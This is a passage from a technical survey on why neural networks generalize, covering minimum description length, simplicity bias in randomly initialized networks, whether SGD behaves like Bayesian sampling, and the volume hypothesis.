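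A much shorter program also fits. It contains the rule and a procedure that turns a number, the seed, into a patternless function that flips about 10% of all answers. Any one seed has about a 2^-4,690 chance of producing flips that match all 10,000 training labels, so we can expect to find a match among somewhat more than 2^4,690 seeds. Writing down the matching seed takes only about 4,690 bits. But the program also flips 10% of its answers on new inputs, where the flips are unrelated to the noise. Its error there is 18%, because it flips an answer whose label is correct with probability 0.1 × 0.9 and fails to flip one whose label is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.1.

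Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest fitting program ends up with exactly this error as the data grow. For a noise rate L, the limit is

error = 2L(1 − L)

The shortest program overfits, but only to a bounded degree, and it is still better than guessing for any L below one half. In this example, preferring the shorter program means choosing the worse of two that fit, because storing the exceptions would be harmless but takes more bits.

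The Occam bound is consistent with this result but much looser. Recording which labels are wrong takes H(L) = −L log L − (1 − L) log(1 − L) bits per example, or 0.469 at 10% noise. With that value, the general formula limits the error to 40%. Manoj and Srebro's sharper version for programs that fit perfectly limits it to 1 − 2^-H(L), or 28%. This limit holds even if the rule's mistakes depend on the input in a complicated way. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether the shortest program ever does that badly.

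Networks behave similarly. When Zhang and colleagues randomized some of the labels, networks still fitted all of them, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. Wilson reproduced this pattern with a Gaussian process, an older and much better understood kind of model. He calls such overfitting benign, but it may not be by Manoj and Srebro's standard, because a method can do fairly well on new data and still do worse than if it had ignored the noise. Manoj and Srebro's proof doesn't carry over to networks. The short program's procedure for using the seed takes an extremely long time to run, and they leave open what happens for the smallest network that fits.

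### Trading length against mistakes

A learner could instead accept some training errors when avoiding them would take too many bits. Grünwald and Vitányi describe the standard way to do this, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. It chooses the theory that minimizes the length of the theory plus the length of the data when described using the theory. For labels, the second part is a record of the theory's mistakes. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) study a version that multiplies the theory's length by a number λ. Ordinary MDL has λ = 1, and higher values penalize long theories more heavily.

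If the rule's mistakes are pure random noise, ordinary MDL eventually reaches the lowest possible error, although no fixed number of examples guarantees that it has come close. Otherwise, it can fail. In Zhu and Srebro's construction, each input is an endless string of bits, and each available rule reads one bit and returns it as the label. The first bit matches the label 90% of the time. Suppose each of the remaining bits matches it 75% of the time.

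With 1,000 examples, recording the first bit's mistakes takes about 469 bits. The chance that a given one of the other bits matches all 1,000 labels is 0.75^1,000, or about 2^-415. If we look through enough bits, we will find one that does. Writing down its position takes around 415 bits, and there are no mistakes to record. So MDL picks the bit that is wrong a quarter of the time over the one that is wrong a tenth of the time, and more data widens the difference between the two description lengths.

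The table gives the worst error the learner can end up with, over all data sources and description languages, when some short rule has an error of 10%. The figures follow from Zhu and Srebro's formula.

| Weight on length, λ | Worst eventual error |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 (ordinary MDL) | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |
| Growing in proportion to √n | 10% |

Reaching 10% is guaranteed only if λ grows with the amount of data. For a million examples and a 300-bit rule, Zhu and Srebro's formula suggests a λ of about 56, so each extra bit in the rule must save about 56 bits in the record of mistakes. The universal prior corresponds to λ = 1, which in the worst case is too weak a preference for brevity to prevent overfitting.

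The choice of language also matters. With λ near 0, the learner essentially takes the shortest description that fits every label, and in a badly chosen language this description can be wrong almost all the time. If the language is a universal programming language, Manoj and Srebro's limit of 28% applies. A universal language has short ways to add exceptions to a good rule, so the learner can fit the noise without abandoning the rule.

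### Averaging over programs

Much of the damage from random noise comes from choosing a single program. In the example with the seeds, many programs of nearly the same length fit all the training labels. Each flips about 10% of new answers, but they flip different ones, so a weighted vote among them recovers the original rule. Solomonoff induction averages over programs in this way, and its bound on total log loss ensures that its probabilities approach the true 90% and 10%. Guessing the more likely label then gives an error rate of 10%, compared with 18% for the shortest program.

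Averaging doesn't help if the average leaves out the right kind of model. *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2026) considers a Bayesian learner who assumes that the labels come from one of the available rules plus random flips. When that assumption is false, the learner's full average over rules can also end up worse than the best single rule, however much data the learner sees. The universal prior covers far more than the one-bit rules in the example above. It includes a program that takes a majority vote over many of the 75% bits, which would get nearly every label right. With enough data, the universal mixture would predict about as well as that program.

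Real learners usually pick one model, and they rarely find the best one. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (Li, Teng and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that predicts a sequence step by step and chooses a model again at each step. If the learner's total description is always within a fixed number of bits of the shortest, and λ is at least 1, its total squared error is finite. But the upper bound on that error is proportional to 2^K, where K is the length of the true model, and the paper shows that for some sets of models this is close to the best possible bound. For a 200-bit true model, the bound exceeds 10^60, compared with about 139 for Solomonoff induction.

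With λ below 1, a learner within a fixed number of bits of the minimum can go on making errors forever, because it can write the data it has seen into the model. Li and colleagues prove that if the tolerance is instead a percentage, such as 1% above the minimum, no value of λ guarantees success. The tolerance then grows with the data, reaching 10,000 bits for data that take a million bits to describe, so a bad model can stay within it indefinitely. There is no proof that network training gets within a fixed number of bits of the shortest description, so these results don't guarantee that it avoids overfitting, even if it favours short descriptions.

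## Do networks with random weights favour simple functions?

Trained networks may have short descriptions because of the parameter-function map, the training procedure, or both. To study the map alone, researchers skip training, draw a network's weights at random many times, and count how often each function comes up. In small networks of the usual kinds, a few functions come up vastly more often than the rest, and these have regular input-output tables. It is less clear that they are common because they have short programs.

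### A bound for any simple map

The argument that connects the map to program length comes from Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. They consider any fixed procedure that turns inputs into outputs, such as the folding of RNA sequences into shapes. If someone draws the inputs at random, the probability of an output x has an upper limit:

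P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) + b)

Here K̃ is a computable stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity, usually based on how well a standard method compresses x. The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. For a neural network, the input is a weight setting and the output is the table of the function the network computes with those weights.

As in the proof of the coding theorem, we can give common outputs short code words. If the map's inputs are n bits long, we can run it on all 2^n of them, find the fraction P(x) that produce each output x, and give x a code word of about −log P(x) bits. K(x) is therefore at most −log P(x) plus the bits needed to describe the map and n.

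According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, such a bias is to be expected when a map has far more inputs than outputs, a large number of outputs, and a short description. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* that neural networks meet these conditions.

But the bound doesn't show that a map has any bias, because a map that copies its input satisfies it and makes all outputs equally likely. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) acknowledges this, and adds that the bound has been rigorously proved only for true Kolmogorov complexity and sufficiently complex outputs. The version with K̃ works well in small systems, but theorists don't fully understand why.

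The bound is also only an upper bound. Under the universal prior, a short program guarantees a high probability, because the reference machine can run that program. A network can't run arbitrary programs, so a function with a short program may still be rare. Mingard and colleagues give the example of a function that takes five binary digits and returns 1 when the last two match. Its output table is 1001 repeated eight times, so a short program can produce it, but the function never came up in 100 million random networks.

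*Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* examines outputs whose probabilities are far below the bound. We can specify a weight setting that produces an output x by describing x and then giving the setting's position in a list of all settings that produce x. If x's probability is 2^30 times smaller than the bound, this list is so short that each setting on it has a description about 30 bits shorter than usual. Fewer than one setting in 2^30 can have such a short description, so all outputs this far below the bound have a combined probability of at most about 2^-30. A random network will therefore hardly ever compute one of these functions, and its bias is a handicap if the right answers happen to follow one.

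### Sampling a hundred million networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the idea on the 2^128 functions of seven binary digits. Their network had two hidden layers of 40 units. Each unit computed a weighted sum and applied the ReLU activation function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The researchers sampled up to ten billion weight settings and ranked the functions by how often they came up. The function ranked r had a probability of about 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and the rarest about 3 × 10^-41. The relation between rank and probability hardly changed when the researchers sampled the weights from other distributions.

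They measured complexity with a formula based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. The algorithm reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each ending where it stops matching anything earlier in the string. The complexity score is the number of pieces, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times the base-2 logarithm of the string's length, which is 7 for a table of 128 bits. The alternating table 0101... has three pieces (a 0, a 1, and one long repetition), so its score is 21. All-zero and all-one tables score 7 by definition. The highest score among 100 million tables that Mingard and colleagues generated at random was about 179.

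All the common functions had low scores. The networks also generalized better after training when the function they had to learn had a low score.

However, sampling can only reveal the most common functions. The formula gives about 1.1 million functions a probability above one in 100 million, and together they account for only about 16% of random networks. The other 84% compute functions too rare to show up reliably in a sample of that size, so the curve is an extrapolation for them. Functions of four binary digits allow a fuller check, because there are only 65,536 of them. Mingard and colleagues sampled enough networks in this case to see functions that are much less probable than they would be under a uniform prior.

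### Weakening the bias

A correlation between common functions and simple ones doesn't show that the bias toward simple functions causes good generalization. Some other property of the network might be responsible, and researchers had found no way to change the bias much in ReLU networks. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025), the published version of their 2023 study, used a different activation function, tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1.

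In a tanh network, the strength of the bias towards simple functions depends on σ_w, which sets the spread of the random initial weights. As σ_w grows, the network enters the chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer until similar inputs get unrelated outputs. Mingard and colleagues prove that for infinitely wide networks, the prior becomes uniform over functions as depth and σ_w go to infinity. Such a network would have no inductive bias, like the learner in the no-free-lunch count. A neural network can therefore have a uniform prior over functions in this limit, but the networks that engineers use do not.

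The experiments used ten layers of 40 units. With σ_w = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network. With σ_w = 8, it was much flatter, although the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 2^-128, so the simplest functions each had a probability of only about 3 in 10^14.

Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network, from 1,000 random initializations, on 64 of the 128 inputs until they fitted every label, and tested them on the other 64. When the target function was simple, the σ_w = 8 networks made many more errors than the σ_w = 1 networks. When it was very complex, both did badly. The σ_w = 1 networks typically found functions simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically found more complex ones. In another test, with 100 training examples and 10,000 runs, no σ_w = 1 solution scored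 much above 70 and no σ_w = 8 solution scored much below it.

A factor of 10^25 in favour of simple functions can be too little because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of a function halves with each extra bit, these two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any complexity. Mingard and colleagues found this nearly flat distribution for σ_w = 1. If the probability falls more slowly, a random network is more likely to compute a complex function, because there are so many more of them.

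We can estimate how this affects the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a function of complexity K has probability proportional to 2^(−αK), there are 2^(K−1) functions of complexity K for each K up to 128, and a wrong function matches each training label with probability one half. The table shows how many examples the learner needs before a 20-bit target has as much weight as all the wrong functions that fit the labels by chance combined.

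| Strength of the bias, α | Advantage of one 20-bit function over one 120-bit function | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2^100 | 26 |
| 0.9 | 2^90 | 34 |
| 0.65 | 2^65 | 59 |
| 0 (uniform) | none | 128 |

With α = 0.65, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average one, as in the σ_w = 8 networks. On these assumptions, 64 examples are enough for targets of up to about 58 bits when α is 1, but only up to about 28 bits when α is 0.65. This fits the experiments, where the weaker bias did most harm on simple targets. A prior can therefore strongly favour simple functions and still generalize badly if probability falls too slowly as complexity increases.

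According to the published abstract, the networks' bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. This overstates the evidence. The measured distribution was only nearly flat, and Mingard and colleagues note that the Lempel-Ziv score exaggerates differences between very complex tables. Changing σ_w also changes how signals pass through the network during training, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the prior.

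### Lopsided functions

Common functions could have low scores because the networks favour some simpler property that tends to go with short programs. One candidate is low entropy, which means that a function gives the same answer for most inputs. Its table of outputs then has few ones or few zeros, which makes it easy to compress.

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that the simplest neural network has this bias. Their perceptron is a single unit that returns 1 when the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. They showed that, with n binary inputs and random weights, the number of possible inputs for which the perceptron returns 1 is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 2^n − 1. The theorem requires only that positive and negative values of each weight are equally likely, whatever the other weights are.

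The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Take two inputs with weights of size 1 and 2:

- If both weights are positive, the perceptron returns 1 for three inputs: 01, 10 and 11.
- If the weights are −1 and 2, it returns 1 for two inputs: 01 and 11.
- If the weights are 1 and −2, it returns 1 for one input: 10.
- If both weights are negative, it never returns 1.

The four choices of signs are equally likely and each gives a different count, so the four counts are equally likely too. The general proof shows that this holds for any number of inputs and practically any sizes. With seven inputs, the function that always returns 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128. If all 2^128 tables were equally likely, its probability would be 2^-128.

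Unlike the bound, this result proves that a bias exists. It doesn't rely on the bound or on any measure of program length. Mingard and colleagues also prove that, in the limit of infinite width, adding ReLU layers strengthens the bias towards lopsided functions.

But this bias can't be the whole explanation. A prior could give every number of ones from 0 to 128 the same probability and make all tables with the same number of ones equally likely. A learner with this prior predicts by Laplace's rule of succession. Its predictions depend on how many training answers were 1 but not on which inputs had those answers, so it could never learn functions like returning an input's last digit, which networks can learn.

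Even among functions that return 1 equally often, random networks produce some more often than others. Mingard and colleagues report that 0101... is far more common than the average table with equally many zeros and ones. In perceptrons, these differences depend on how the experimenter draws the weights. Drawing them from a uniform distribution instead of a bell curve weakened the bias towards low Lempel-Ziv scores.

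### Smooth functions and short programs

Another candidate is smoothness, meaning that the output seldom changes when the input changes slightly. This is close to the preference for low frequencies that Belrose described in the 2024 dispute. For a function of binary digits, we can measure smoothness by counting the digits that would each change the output if flipped alone, then averaging that count over all inputs.

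| Function of seven binary digits | Share of inputs with answer 1 | Average number of digits that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The last digit | 1/2 | 1 |
| Whether the last two digits match | 1/2 | 2 |
| Whether the number of ones is odd (parity) | 1/2 | 7 |
| A typical random table | about 1/2 | about 3.5 |

Every function in the table except the random one has a short program in an ordinary programming language. Parity is nevertheless the least smooth function possible, because flipping any digit changes the answer. It can therefore help distinguish a preference for short programs from a preference for smooth functions.

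Mingard and colleagues trained networks with σ_w = 1 on 16 of the 32 inputs for functions of five digits. The networks generalized well when the task was to return the fourth digit, less well when it was to detect whether the last two digits matched, and worse than guessing when it was to compute parity. This order follows smoothness more closely than program length. The evidence isn't decisive, since parity takes slightly more code than copying a digit and the experiment covered only a few functions. With seven digits and 100 of the 128 inputs for training, the networks learned parity well, so enough data can overcome this bias as long as the network can represent the function.

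*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes a related bias towards functions of low degree. If we write each binary digit as 1 or −1, any function of the digits is a sum of products of digits, each with some coefficient. The degree is the number of digits in the largest product. The function that returns the last digit has degree 1, and seven-digit parity has degree 7. The paper notes that we can also regard degree as a rough version of Kolmogorov complexity, in a language where a product of n digits takes code of length n. Parity is among the most complex functions in that language, although it is simple in Python. A preference for simplicity could therefore make parity easy or hard for a network to learn, depending on whether simplicity means a short Python program or a low degree.

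The usual complexity measures tend to agree, so they don't separate these explanations well. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability was also related to the size of its smallest logical formula and to two measures of how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Mingard and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that their results don't depend on Lempel-Ziv compression. But because the measures agree, most of their data would look much the same if networks favoured smooth functions and program length didn't matter.

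This matters most in the experiments on images, where researchers replaced the Lempel-Ziv score with the critical sample ratio, the share of images for which some small change would change the label. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that random convolutional networks, a type designed for images, usually labelled a set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in ways that had a low ratio. Mingard and colleagues found that raising σ_w made high ratios more common in random networks and made trained networks less accurate on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. These results show that the bias extends beyond toy problems, but the critical sample ratio measures smoothness, and a smooth function needn't have a short program.

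### Language models before training

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues also looked for a preference for low complexity in language models. They compared sequences generated by GPT-2 with random weights, by GPT-2 after training, and by uniform random sampling. For sequences of length 100, both versions of GPT-2 produced less complex output on average than uniform sampling did. The untrained networks could also complete ten-bit strings with some success when the strings had low complexity.

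So the bias isn't limited to classifiers, but it takes little regularity to produce less complex output than uniform sampling does, since most uniformly random sequences barely compress. A hundred tosses of a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten compress to about 47 bits on average, though their only regularity is a surplus of heads. Goldblum and colleagues describe the preference they found as one for repetition, a very simple kind of regularity. A network could favour repetition without favouring, say, a sequence that counts upwards in binary.

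The bias also differs between architectures. Mingard and colleagues found in 2019 that a network with one hidden layer had a stronger bias than a perceptron. In tanh networks, the bias depends on both depth and σ_w, while in ReLU networks it barely changes with σ_w. We would expect this, because scaling up a ReLU network's weights mostly makes its output larger without changing its sign. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Teney and colleagues found in 2024 that most weight settings of a random network give functions of a "characteristic (often low) complexity". On this account, each architecture has a typical complexity, which need not be low. The universal prior for a fixed reference machine doesn't depend on the architecture, so a forecast based on it would be the same for every architecture.

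### One compressor or a universal prior?

The Lempel-Ziv score detects repeated pieces and little else. A pseudorandom generator with a short seed can produce a table that gets a high score even if the table's shortest program is short. So a prior based on this score behaves quite differently from the universal prior on any data whose pattern isn't repetition.

A better compressor couldn't settle whether seven-digit functions follow the universal prior either, because their tables are too short. On the invented machine in the first section, the program for the alternating table was only 72 bits shorter than one that quotes a patternless table. An interpreter that runs one ordinary programming language in another is usually far longer than 72 bits, so the invariance theorem doesn't rule out a machine on which the patternless table has the shorter program. The proof of the bound also requires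 the description of the map to be much shorter than the descriptions of its outputs, but code that runs a ten-layer network probably takes more than 128 bits, the length of a whole table. So the bound's success on these tables is an empirical finding about a particular compressor.

This supports Sterkenburg's objection to the comparison with Solomonoff induction. The networks' prior resembles that of one popular compression algorithm, and he sees no use in treating it as a proxy for "the" universal prior.

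In 2023, Mingard and colleagues wrote that much more work was needed to tell whether the connections between neural networks and Solomonoff induction were "superficial or profound". They pointed out that networks are computable and so cannot reproduce the universal prior. They claimed only a "qualitative similarity", in that both keep every hypothesis and give exponentially more weight to simple ones. In the 2025 version, they call the link an interesting direction to explore and add that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other biases that arise in training.

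The network's own prior can help to explain generalization even if it doesn't resemble the universal one. The probabilities P(f) of a random network can serve as the weights in the Occam bound. Mingard and colleagues give the version for a function f that fits all m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 64 examples and δ at 5%, a function that one random network in a hundred computes has a test error of at most about 12%. For a function with a probability of one in 100 million, the bound is about 33%. For one with the average probability of 2^-128, the bound is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The calculation does not use program length. The bound is useful only if training finds a function that random weights produce often enough.

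## Does training choose functions as often as random weights produce them?

Neural networks are trained by gradient descent, which starts from a single random setting of the weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of error. This differs from drawing weights at random until one setting works, so training could end at functions that random weights hardly ever compute. A bound based on P(f) would then guarantee nothing.

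Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, argue that this mostly doesn't happen. Their hypothesis compares two probabilities for each function f that fits a training set S:

- P_B(f|S) is the share of random weight settings that compute f, among all the random settings that fit S. It equals P(f) divided by the total probability of all the functions that fit.
- P_SGD(f|S) is the share of training runs that end at f, when each run starts from a new random setting and stops once it fits S.

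The hypothesis is that these two probabilities are roughly equal. P_B comes from updating the network's own prior by Bayes' rule, so if the hypothesis is right, training acts much like a Bayesian learner with that prior.

Training can choose a function more or less often than random weights produce it. Suppose a network has one weight, drawn evenly from the range 0 to 10. Weights from 0 to 1 compute function A, weights from 6 to 9 compute function B, and only these two functions fit the data. Random weights that fit the data then compute B three times out of four. But if the loss slopes down towards A everywhere below 5 and towards B everywhere above 5, training from a random starting weight ends at each function half the time. The frequencies differ because random draws depend on a function's volume, meaning how much of weight space computes it, while training depends on its basin of attraction,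 the set of starting points that lead to it.

Mingard and colleagues expect such mismatches to matter little in real networks, because volumes there differ by many orders of magnitude. They present this argument as heuristic. In the example, training triples A's odds, which would make no practical difference if B had 10^20 times A's volume.

### A million training runs

They tested the hypothesis by training a network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. The network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units and was trained on 10,000 images. They defined a function as a set of labels for 100 test images, so about 10^30 functions fitted the training data. They trained the network a million times and counted how often each function came up.

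They could not measure P_B by sampling random weights, because random weights would almost never fit 10,000 labels. Instead, they drew a million functions from the neural network Gaussian process, the description of very wide random networks that Belrose brought up in 2024.

The two samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the training runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws, and a few tens of them accounted for 90% of each. For the common functions, the probabilities under training and under the Gaussian process usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The probabilities also agreed well for convolutional networks on pictures of clothing, for a network that classified film reviews, and for several variants of SGD.

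This is weaker evidence than 913 matching functions might suggest. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so multiplying the error rates of individual images gave good estimates of how often several errors occurred together. About 100 error rates therefore determine the probabilities of all the functions. Any two learners that often misclassify the same few digits will give hundreds of functions similar probabilities, even if the learners have little else in common.

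The Gaussian process also only approximates random draws of the actual network. Mingard and colleagues mention that Wenzel and colleagues found larger differences in 2020, when they used another method to approximate Bayesian networks of finite width.

### Where training and the prior disagree

Agreement was much worse when some of the training labels were wrong. Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the labels and compared the two methods on 50 test images. Training still found the functions that the prior favours, since 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws were functions that also appeared in the training runs. But only 24.3% of the training runs ended at functions that appeared among the Gaussian process draws. Training had a test error of 13.4%, against 5.8% for the Gaussian process.

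Their explanation is that wrong labels weaken the preference for any particular function. Many functions then have similar probabilities, and the path of training can determine which one it finds. The hypothesis is therefore most accurate when a few functions have most of the probability after the prior is updated, which may not be true of real datasets with many labelling mistakes.

Training settings also make a difference, although P_B does not depend on them. With Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, the average test error was 1.13% with batches of 32 images and 2.67% with batches of 512. Making the steps four times as large reduced the error for batches of 512 to 2.14%. With a different loss function, larger batches improved the results instead. These effects are small compared with the gap between a 2% error and the 50% error of guessing. Mingard and colleagues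 distinguish why networks generalize at all from why some do slightly better than others, and offer the prior as an answer only to the first question.

Results differed more for the neural tangent kernel, which describes gradient descent in the limit of infinite width and infinitely small steps. In ten million samples, it never produced the functions that made up 34% of ordinary training runs.

If secure ciphers exist, no practical training method can satisfy the hypothesis on every problem. Suppose each input is a block of text, its label is the first bit of that block after encryption with a secret key, and a network with a million weights, each either +1 or −1, can carry out the encryption. Every function the network can compute has probability at least 2^-1,000,000. By the bound at the end of the previous section, a random setting of the weights that fits 100 million examples will almost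 certainly have an error below 1% on new blocks. Finding such a setting by random draws would take impractically long, and a training method that found one quickly would break the cipher. Gradient descent must therefore do little better than guessing on new blocks, while P_B is concentrated on functions that are almost always right.

### Guessing until the network fits

When the training set is small, researchers can draw complete sets of random weights until one fits the data. Chiang and colleagues did this in 2022 and called the method guess-and-check. They reported that on very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that good solutions occupy much more of weight space than bad ones, so gradient descent needs no special bias of its own to find them.

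Guess-and-check must generalize if random weights compute the correct function often enough, as the bound based on P(f) implies. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* explains why. If the correct function has probability p, the method stops after at most 1/p guesses on average, so it has few chances to find a wrong function that fits the training data by luck. Researchers still dispute whether gradient descent gives the same results.

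Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that networks trained with SGD generalized better than networks found by guessing, on tasks with two classes and up to 32 training examples. They compared only networks without training errors and left out common aids to generalization, such as penalties on large weights. They attributed the earlier agreement between the two methods to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and normalized the loss.

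Guess-and-check is impractical for much larger training sets. If random networks produced every labeling equally often, about one in four billion (2^32) would fit 32 examples with two classes. With ten classes and 600 examples, it would be one in 10^600. For small training sets, the odds can be worse than these estimates, as Peleg and Hein note, because many random networks give nearly every input the same label.

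*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* gets around this by estimating how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. Its main network has about 76,000 weights, each +1 or −1. A program moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and each visit to a combination adds a penalty that makes the program less likely to return to it. Once the program visits all combinations about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each one is. The table gives the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit every training image, and the test accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent on the whole training set at once. The last column, calculated from those accuracies, is the random networks' error rate divided by the trained networks' error rate.

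| Dataset and training images | Random weights that fit | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Ratio of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST, 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

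Guessing would get 10% right. Random networks that fit 600 training digits get 75% right, so most of the improvement over guessing doesn't require gradient descent. With 30 training digits, gradient descent improves on the random networks by more than they improve on guessing.

The paper concludes that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of E. Yang and colleagues, who used larger training sets and a simulation method from physics. In many of the models Yang's group tested, the typical solution did at least as well as carefully tuned SGD. The Gaussian process's slight lead over SGD with 10,000 digits also fits this explanation, although that network and method were very different.

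But the table only partly supports the conclusion. On clothing, gradient descent's advantage shrinks by either measure. On digits, the gap in points shrinks mainly because both methods are approaching 100%, while the ratio of mistakes rises. Nobody has followed one network from 30 examples to many thousands with the same method, so we don't know whether the advantage disappears with larger training sets. The advantage with small training sets is well established, since gradient descent was ahead in all 18 combinations of network, dataset and training set size.

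This advantage doesn't seem to come from the randomness of SGD. Training on all the images at once gave higher average accuracy than training on small batches in 16 of the 18 combinations, though often by less than the variation between runs. The advantage must come from following the gradient at all, or from where the runs start and stop.

Ebtekar and colleagues cite both Chiang and colleagues and *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* for the finding that random search generalizes well. That is fair if "well" means better than guessing. They also say the consequences for practical training methods "remain to be seen", and the comparison with gradient descent is a good reason for that caution.

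### Bad solutions that take up little space

Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" networks to do badly on held-out data, and these networks are also relevant to the volume hypothesis. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* compares training to a dance through a minefield because many of them lie close to good solutions in weight space.

However, we can't infer much about how much space poisoned solutions occupy from the fact that some are nearby. Every point on a number line has fractions as close to it as we like, but a point chosen at random is almost never a fraction. If poisoned solutions are similarly rare, training can miss them without any special tendency to avoid them.

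*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) tried to measure this. For a trained network, the paper estimates the probability that randomly drawn weights land in the region around the network's own weights where its outputs hardly change. It calls this probability the network's local volume. The weights are drawn from the actual distribution used for initialization, as Nora Belrose had argued for in the 2024 dispute.

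Scherlis and Belrose estimated this volume by moving away from the trained weights in random directions and recording how far they could go before the outputs changed by a set amount. The volume is sensitive to these distances. In a network with 3.4 million weights, a region that extends 1% further in every direction has about 10^14,700 times the volume. Most of the volume can lie along a few unusually long directions, which a random sample will probably miss, so the estimates tend to be far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this problem by sampling flatter directions more often, but they don't know how close their estimates are to the true volumes.

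They compared a normal and a poisoned network of that size on CIFAR-10. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller volume, as the volume hypothesis predicts. For much of training, though, its volume was larger, because the reward for mistakes had slowed its learning and a network that has learned less usually has a larger volume. Its volume dropped below the normal network's only after about 30,000 steps, around the time the loss on ordinary held-out images separated sharply from the loss on the images that the poisoning rewarded it for getting wrong. A large volume is therefore a sign of good generalization only among networks that fit the training data equally well.

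Volume helps explain which solutions training finds, but good solutions can also have small volumes. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) studies sharp minima, which are low points of the loss where small changes to the weights raise it quickly. It found some that generalize well but take up so little space that training is unlikely to reach them. With more training data, these minima became larger relative to the others.

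Scherlis and Belrose also estimated the local volume of Pythia 31M, a small language model, and put the chance of drawing it at random at about one in 10^360,000,000. This corresponds to a description length of about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight, which is more than the 32 bits used to store a number at ordinary precision. That is far too long to give a useful Occam bound, whereas the retraining method of Qiu and colleagues needs only about one bit per weight for its models. Some of the excess probably comes from underestimating the volume, and some from counting only the weight settings around one trained network, when distant settings may behave the same way.

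Under the strongest form of the volume hypothesis, training samples weight settings exactly as Bayesian updating would. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false, because gradient descent moves to the bottom of a valley much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so its endpoints are not spread through the valley in the Bayesian proportions. They prefer a weaker version that applies only between valleys, in which the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to the share of the initial distribution in the area around it. Their measurements are consistent with this version but don't test it directly, because they measure the volume around an endpoint rather than the volume of the starting points that lead there. They suggest measuring the volume of starting points next.

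### Do larger networks come closer to a simplicity prior?

Hubinger argued from Occam's razor that larger networks generalize better because they approximate a simplicity prior more closely. If the improvement comes from the prior, random weights that fit the data should also generalize better in larger networks.

The results for width are mixed. Peleg and Hein found that widening a network improved the results of SGD but not those of guess-and-check. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, doubling the width of one layer raised the typical accuracy of random solutions by 0.8 to 2.4 points in five of six comparisons and left it almost unchanged in the sixth. In one of E. Yang and colleagues' examples, the advantage of typical solutions over SGD disappeared once the networks were wide enough.

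Theory also gives little support to the idea that width alone brings a network's prior close to the universal prior. As a network of fixed depth gets wider, its prior approaches a Gaussian process that depends on the architecture. That process may favour simple functions, but further widening will not make it favour all short programs.

The evidence on depth supports Hubinger's claim even less. Peleg and Hein found that extra depth was harmful overall. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, adding a layer improved the random solutions in three comparisons and made them worse in three, while the accuracy of gradient descent fell in all six. Mingard and colleagues later showed that in tanh networks, great depth combined with large initial weights can eliminate the preference for simple functions.

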